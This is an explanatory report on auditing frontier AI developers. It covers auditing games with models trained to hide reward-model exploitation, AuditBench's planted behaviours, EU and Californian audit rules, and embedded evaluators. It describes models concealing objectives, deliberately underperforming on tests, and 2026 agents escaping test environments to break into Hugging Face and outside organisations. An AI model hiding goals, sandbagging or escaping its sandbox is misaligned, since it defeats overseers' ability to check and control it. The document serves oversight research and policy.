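By 2025 researchers at AI companies were using "audit" in a new technical sense. In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour that nobody has described to them, rather than checking the model against a law or a company's promise.

To find out whether such searches work, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game. A red team trained a language model to exploit biases in the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The team also trained the language model not to reveal that it was doing so. If the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for instance, the language model would add chocolate where it didn't belong.

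Four blue teams, which did not know the objective, then tried to find it by questioning the model, studying its internal activity or searching its training data. Three succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' call for access to material beyond the model itself, but with only one failed team, the effect of the data can't be separated from the teams' skill.

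Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they have learned the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with a version of Claude and built 56 models for it to investigate. They trained four models to show each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. Two further training methods, one more effective than the other, taught them not to disclose it.

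The investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool, and then it listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on every model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
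| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods in which another AI model writes a wide range of prompts. In one case, researchers had planted in a model a habit of giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, much as a housing tester would, and found the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

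White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been trained on documents and given the weaker training in concealment, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. The honesty tool did the most harm, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator wasted effort on them.

These results count against the assumption that more access automatically produces a better audit. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, because the investigator had no training data to search and the three best tools could not be used through an ordinary chat window. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation would fail on such a model, because the evaluation relies on seeing the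 best the model can do.

On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training in concealment, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. The benchmark is also easier than a real investigation because every model in it had a planted behaviour. A real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find, and a developer could do little with the auditor's findings if nine out of ten were wrong.

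## Third-party audits in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals test their early models, though no law required them to. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and the drafters changed their minds several times about whether to make outside examination of the most capable models compulsory.

### From products to foundation models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated AI systems much like lifts or medical devices, which have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements, before anyone can sell them. The vendor of a résumé screener would have done this check itself. Outside organisations called notified bodies would have checked only some systems, such as certain biometric software and AI in products that already needed an outside check.

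The proposal had no rules for foundation models, on which companies build such products. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, when it adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* calls these rules perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

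Under Parliament's Article 28b, a developer would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks throughout development. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that developers "may seek to rely on" independent experts to do so, and Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* says that the experts "can be consulted". On either reading, a developer could have complied without letting an outsider test its model.

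Supporters of mandatory audits wanted more. That May, Shevlane and colleagues had urged governments to require external audits of models that might pose extreme risks. Others wanted independent auditors to check both the model and its training data for bias and security problems. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect that data, and one fault in the model can spread to every product built on it.

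Some developers accepted oversight but wanted it to cover fewer models. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI supported "robust oversight" of models released commercially. It asked lawmakers to be cautious about regulating development, to avoid stifling researchers who share models freely.

### The case for self-regulation

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by TechInformed. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would initially carry no sanctions. Developers would publish technical data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and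 Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would draw up guidelines.

The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology, and they did not want to impose "un-tested norms". Their objection to untested norms resembles TechNet's in the American inquiry, and it was fair, because evaluators had no accepted standards in 2023. Their argument about use works well for a résumé screener, whose effects depend on how an employer uses it, but badly for a model that can break into computer networks, because the model acquires that ability in training, before any customer uses it.

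Critics saw the influence of Aleph Alpha and Mistral, two European developers, and complained that no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November.

### Articles 55 and 56

Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Parliament kept binding duties for the most capable models, and developers could show compliance by following a code.

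Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must also "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Article 55*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble refers to independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

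Article 56 directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Developers may rely on a code until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that follows neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The negotiators left it to the code's drafters to decide whether anyone outside the developer would have to test a model.

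### What the Code requires

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter on safety and security. In their first draft, in November 2024, they called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) included outside assessment as one of 16 commitments for the most capable models. It would have committed developers to obtaining independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, unless a model could be deemed safe enough.

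The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), appeared on July 10. It has ten commitments on safety and security. Under Appendix 3.5, developers "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the developers' own tests. This requirement is narrower than the one in the March draft, because the external evaluators test the model but do not have to assess the developer's wider risk analysis.

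The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, adequate information security and, if they will see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The developer must give them adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer must also provide enough computing power and may not store or analyse the test runs without the evaluators' permission. These terms are much better than those ARC Evals had for GPT-4, though the Code requires the deeper forms of access only "as appropriate".

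Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain how their findings influenced the decision to release.

The Code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they cover only the evaluators a developer selects.

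None of this is an audit in the sense used by Brundage and colleagues, because no outsider has to give an opinion on whether the developer follows the Code. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires an outside opinion on compliance every year. The Code mentions "third-party auditors" who could provide assurance to a company's board, but does not require a developer to hire one.

### Two ways to do without an evaluator

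A developer can skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known feature likely to increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of Claude together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

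The exemption applies to one risk at a time. If the smaller model scored lower on biological weapons but higher on hacking, it would still need outside evaluators for hacking.

Exempting smaller versions of a tested model is reasonable, but the rules also allow some models that no outsider has tested to serve as the reference. A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 qualifies if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The appendix also doesn't expressly prevent a developer from using an exempted model as the reference for the next one. If ten successive releases each scored 1% higher than the one before, the last would score about 10% higher than the original reference model. The AI Office could object if it noticed that the risk had materially increased.

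The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release through no fault of the developer. But the developer also has some control over whether its search succeeds, since it sets the terms it offers evaluators. The developer must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office.

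### Objections

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code contained measures that went far beyond the Act. This was a fair criticism of the Code's provisions on external evaluators, because Article 55 does not require them. The drafters could answer that the article requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and that leading developers were already using outside testers. Developers can also comply with the Act without following the Code.

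Evaluators have complained mainly about access, which developers often restrict in ways that make tests less rigorous. The Code addresses much of this complaint by listing what evaluators may need, but the developer is the first to judge what is "adequate".

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that they had designed the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Demand for evaluators could then grow much faster than supply, and more developers could plausibly claim that they had found no qualified evaluators. The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

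### Who signed, and who did the testing

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

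Signing is voluntary, but it affects how the European Commission enforces the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. A signatory that skipped external evaluation without a valid exception could therefore expect questions from the Commission, whereas a non-signatory such as Meta could argue that its internal tests were enough.

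The rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. METR tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Much the same organisations had tested earlier models voluntarily, so their involvement is weak evidence that the Code changed anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares testing at eight developers, including non-signatories such as Meta and DeepSeek, with the Code's requirements.

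### The Commission's own evaluations

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate a model directly, either when the developer hasn't supplied enough information to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

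The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. In an urgent case it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

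| | Evaluators under the Code | Experts under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The developer | The Commission |
| When they test | Before release, unless an exception applies, and afterwards | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model |
| Access | Adequate for the tests, with deeper access as appropriate | Set by the Commission, up to an employee's level or beyond |
| What follows | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | The Commission can use the findings to enforce the Act |

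These powers provide much of what *Outsider Oversight* and Casper and colleagues had asked for, since a public authority chooses the examiner and decides what access to give. Finding examiners may be harder, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Organisations that have tested frontier models usually have such contracts, so the most experienced candidates may look the least independent, though the regulation does not automatically exclude them.

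### The first questions to developers

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

By then, models had caused harm during testing. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. On November 6 the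 AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Her statement fits the Code better than it fits Article 55 of the Act. The difference may not matter to the two companies, since both signed the Code, but it could matter in a dispute with Meta, which did not sign.

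She also said the Commission could open investigations. By early December, it had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine over the incidents.

Lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents, because they think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Code has a similar gap, because it requires the full risk assessment, including any external evaluation, before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so an evaluation timed for release could have come too late.

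## Audits of frontier developers: designs, laws and embedded evaluators

In January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack, Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing an entire frontier developer, including the models that only its staff use. The auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own written policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

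Suppose a developer says that its new model will not help anyone break into a computer network. To verify this, an auditor could repeat the developer's tests and check that customers use the version that was tested. Even if the claim is true, the company might still be careless, for example if hundreds of employees could copy the model and remove its safeguards. An auditor applying outside standards would look for this fault even though the developer made no claim about it.

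The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, for example to attack computer networks; unintended model behavior, such as pursuing the wrong goal; theft of the model or its users' data; and social effects of widespread use, such as addiction to chatbots.

Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes these audits, and some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models. They know where evaluators lack access, and their organisations would gain if the proposal were adopted.

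### Why a good test of one model can mislead

An auditor who judges a whole developer by one component commits an "abstraction error", which can happen in several ways. For example, developers run many models at once, so a favourable report on the public chatbot provides little information about an unreleased model with wider permissions, such as the agents OpenAI was testing in July.

A developer can also change a product after the audit without changing the model. If it connects the chatbot to a new tool or loosens a filter, the auditor's findings may no longer hold. And parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but still cause harm inside a program that has it carry out a long series of steps.

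Finally, a company with a well-protected public service may still secure its stored models poorly. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews can show who wrote a safety document and whether that person had a reason to play down the risks. But an audit this broad can turn into a review of paperwork, as many of the European platform audits did. Auditors may learn more by testing one dangerous ability carefully than by covering everything superficially.

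### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much an audit leaves unchecked. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Typical access | What the audit can detect | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Queries to several versions of one system, plus some documents and interviews, usually over a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the safeguards | Already feasible |
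| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Grey-box access, internal records and interviews across departments, over months | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of test results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | White-box access to all models, and any document or employee, over several years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
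| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Continuous verification, including inspections of hardware at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They admit that an AAL-1 check would not count as an audit in some other fields. They estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels, but describe these estimates as very uncertain.

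Reliance on samples seriously limits AAL-2 audits. Suppose managers at a company waived a safety rule 200 times in a year and four of the waivers were reckless. An auditor who examined 20 waivers at random would have about a 65% chance of seeing none of the four, and could then honestly report that the sampled decisions were sound. If the company chose the sample, the finding would mean much less.

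AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety, because each side would expect the other to cheat. The methods include tamper-evident records on the computers themselves and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power. When Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels, they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. The dates in the table assume large investments that had not yet begun.

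Findings at any level can go out of date within days. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on and withdraw it when those conditions change. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically in between. They would also count a company's refusal to give access without a good reason against it, as financial auditors do.

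### An auditor of auditors

Outsiders would still have to trust an auditor's claim to have worked at AAL-2. Like Raji and colleagues before them, Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise auditors. Theirs would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees financial auditors. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

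The PCAOB has power over accounting firms because public companies must buy audits, and only firms registered with the board may sign them. A frontier developer with no duty to be audited could hire an auditor who had lost accreditation, or none at all. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will insist on audits. This could work for a developer that wants defence contracts, but a law would cover all developers.

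### California's path towards mandatory audits

California nearly passed such a law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied with the bill's safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that his main objection was that the bill covered large models regardless of the risk they posed.

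Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they argued for outside evaluations of risk, partly because developers don't always volunteer information about their data, security or tests. But SB 53, which he signed later that year, doesn't require audits. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

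The frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 contain claims an auditor could check. For example, if a developer writes that two senior managers approve every release, an auditor could ask to see the approvals. However, SB 53 does not require developers to allow such checks.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so a developer in California can still assess itself.

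Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state before they check whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the rules, which become compulsory in January 2029. Auditors may not examine their own earlier work or accept a job if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe each audit's limitations. A person who was responsible for a developer's safety tests in June 2029 could not audit those tests until June 2030, even after moving to an audit firm.

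The law defines an audit in terms of compliance with state law, so an evaluator who measures how well a model can hack, without judging compliance with any statute, might not have to register. Much of the outside work on frontier models has been of this kind.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential. Auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk can become "independent verification organizations", which must report every year on their methods and funding sources. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls this phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This possible legal benefit might persuade companies to buy audits, but it might also lead them to look for the cheapest one that a court would accept.

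On September 18, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, Newsom brought forward the deadlines for setting up both schemes to 2027 and asked for advice on stricter measures. The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for the state to set safety standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing while a company trains, develops and deploys a model. An audit during training might have examined the controls that failed in July.

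According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any who lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers. The experts who advised on the report included Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, professors who study the governance of technology.

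The recommendations are not law, but legislators could propose bills starting December 7. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention auditors in the statement that CalMatters quotes. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but it did not go as far as endorsing assigned auditors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

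### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, the president and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the European Code of Practice, which has legal consequences.

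The structure resembles American financial auditing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A public company's managers assess its internal controls, which are the routines that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor also reports on those controls. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work.

A common financial control bars the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it. The auditor checks that this rule exists and samples past payments to see whether staff followed it. An AI developer might have a rule that no agent under test can reach the internet without setting off an alarm. An auditor could inspect the network settings, look for alarms that nobody answered and try to connect a test program to the internet without triggering the alarm.

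This kind of audit suits the failures of 2026, because several of them began when agents got out of a test environment. It is less useful for measuring how dangerous a model is. A financial auditor tests the controls and also checks the accounts they protect, but an AI developer has no accounts that sum up its risks, so its auditor would still need evaluations like METR's.

The bigger difference from Sarbanes-Oxley is that the accord has no legal force, whereas an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley can go to prison. The accord did have some influence. When OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

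### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier outside testers mostly measured what a model could do. OpenAI, for example, arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered hacking, deception and long unsupervised tasks. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can also study how the company trained the model, what its monitoring systems flagged and how staff responded.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a brief trial of this approach. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

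Anthropic pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on September 12. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

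Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes many of OpenAI's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, working from company offices | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
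| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined project for each assessor |
| Access | Company computers and internal systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the project |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages and material outside the agreed project |
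| Conversations with staff | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague, except about excluded subjects | Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove information in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions | Assessors may publish after redaction, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

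At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo gets training data and records of what OpenAI's monitors flagged, and can question versions of a model from different points in its training. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

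METR may decide what to look for within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse incidents inside the company.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit and is closer to consultancy. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which may well make the models safer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Under the strict rule that any contract with the developer makes an audit second-party, all these arrangements would count as second-party.

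### How close is this to an employee's access?

METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to the promise, but it excludes model architecture, and an employee who studies a model's risks may need to know how the model works. The access at OpenAI clearly falls short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, asked readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all.

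Access to Slack matters because staff tend to write more candidly to each other than in documents they expect an auditor to read. An assessor who sees only the final safety report cannot tell from it that an engineer objected a week earlier. If the engineer approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with the engineer, so an employee worried about losing their job would probably keep quiet.

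Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule is better than a simple ban, and it protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken remark published. But it also gives OpenAI influence over findings that only its employees could reveal, such as pressure to hurry a test.

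OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points about a pilot. Apollo also described the project as a first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Anthropic offered more access despite the lack of standards.

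Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration. The firings may have left them with a grievance, but they also knew how the company treated outsiders.

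A group of evaluators and researchers had tried to set a standard for embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18, lists five conditions. Its signatories include Brundage, Stephen Casper and Joy Buolamwini, who had not needed anyone's permission for her *Gender Shades* audit.

The forum's first condition is independence. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR appears to meet this condition at Anthropic. Goodfire is a doubtful case because it gives OpenAI practical help. Faculty, which Anthropic has engaged for model evaluations, is also doubtful because its owner, the consultancy Accenture, announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

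OpenAI better meets the condition that companies use several evaluators with different expertise. Anthropic has given only METR the highest of its three tiers of access. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. That requirement conflicts with Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators, which include freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

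The forum accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy and security, as long as the process has a time limit. Anthropic's terms with METR come closest to this standard. Anthropic used them when METR, after several months of deep access, published a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration.

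METR stated that the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Readers could therefore learn that METR saw no clear bottleneck but could not check why. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The report is good evidence that METR can publish conclusions that are awkward for Anthropic, but also that Anthropic can withhold the reasons for them.

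To protect evaluators from retaliation, the forum wants their funding to continue after an unwelcome report. As far as the press has described them, neither company's published terms guarantee an evaluator a second engagement. The forum allows exceptions to access only for sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties. Anthropic goes beyond these exceptions by excluding model architecture and legally privileged information, and OpenAI's restrictions go much further.

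METR's access at Anthropic could support an audit at assurance level AAL-2 and has some features of AAL-3. Whether METR's work there amounts to an audit depends on how it uses the access, because estimating how fast research is advancing is different from judging whether Anthropic follows its safety policy. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They are closer to evaluations of particular systems, done with unusually good information.

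Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot choose them, keep them from examining a subject or end their visit.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Most auditors depend on fees from the developers they audit. If an evaluator had five clients that each paid $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. It might therefore decide a borderline finding in a client's favor, or not ask for one more document. Bauer-Kahan pointed to this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

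METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies will want to work with them again. An evaluator that offended Anthropic would lose no income from it, but could lose its desks, its computers and its access to the next model. Needing these things probably makes METR more dependent on the companies than payment would.

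Brundage and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer, and work under standard terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-2 they would also need varied sources of income, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

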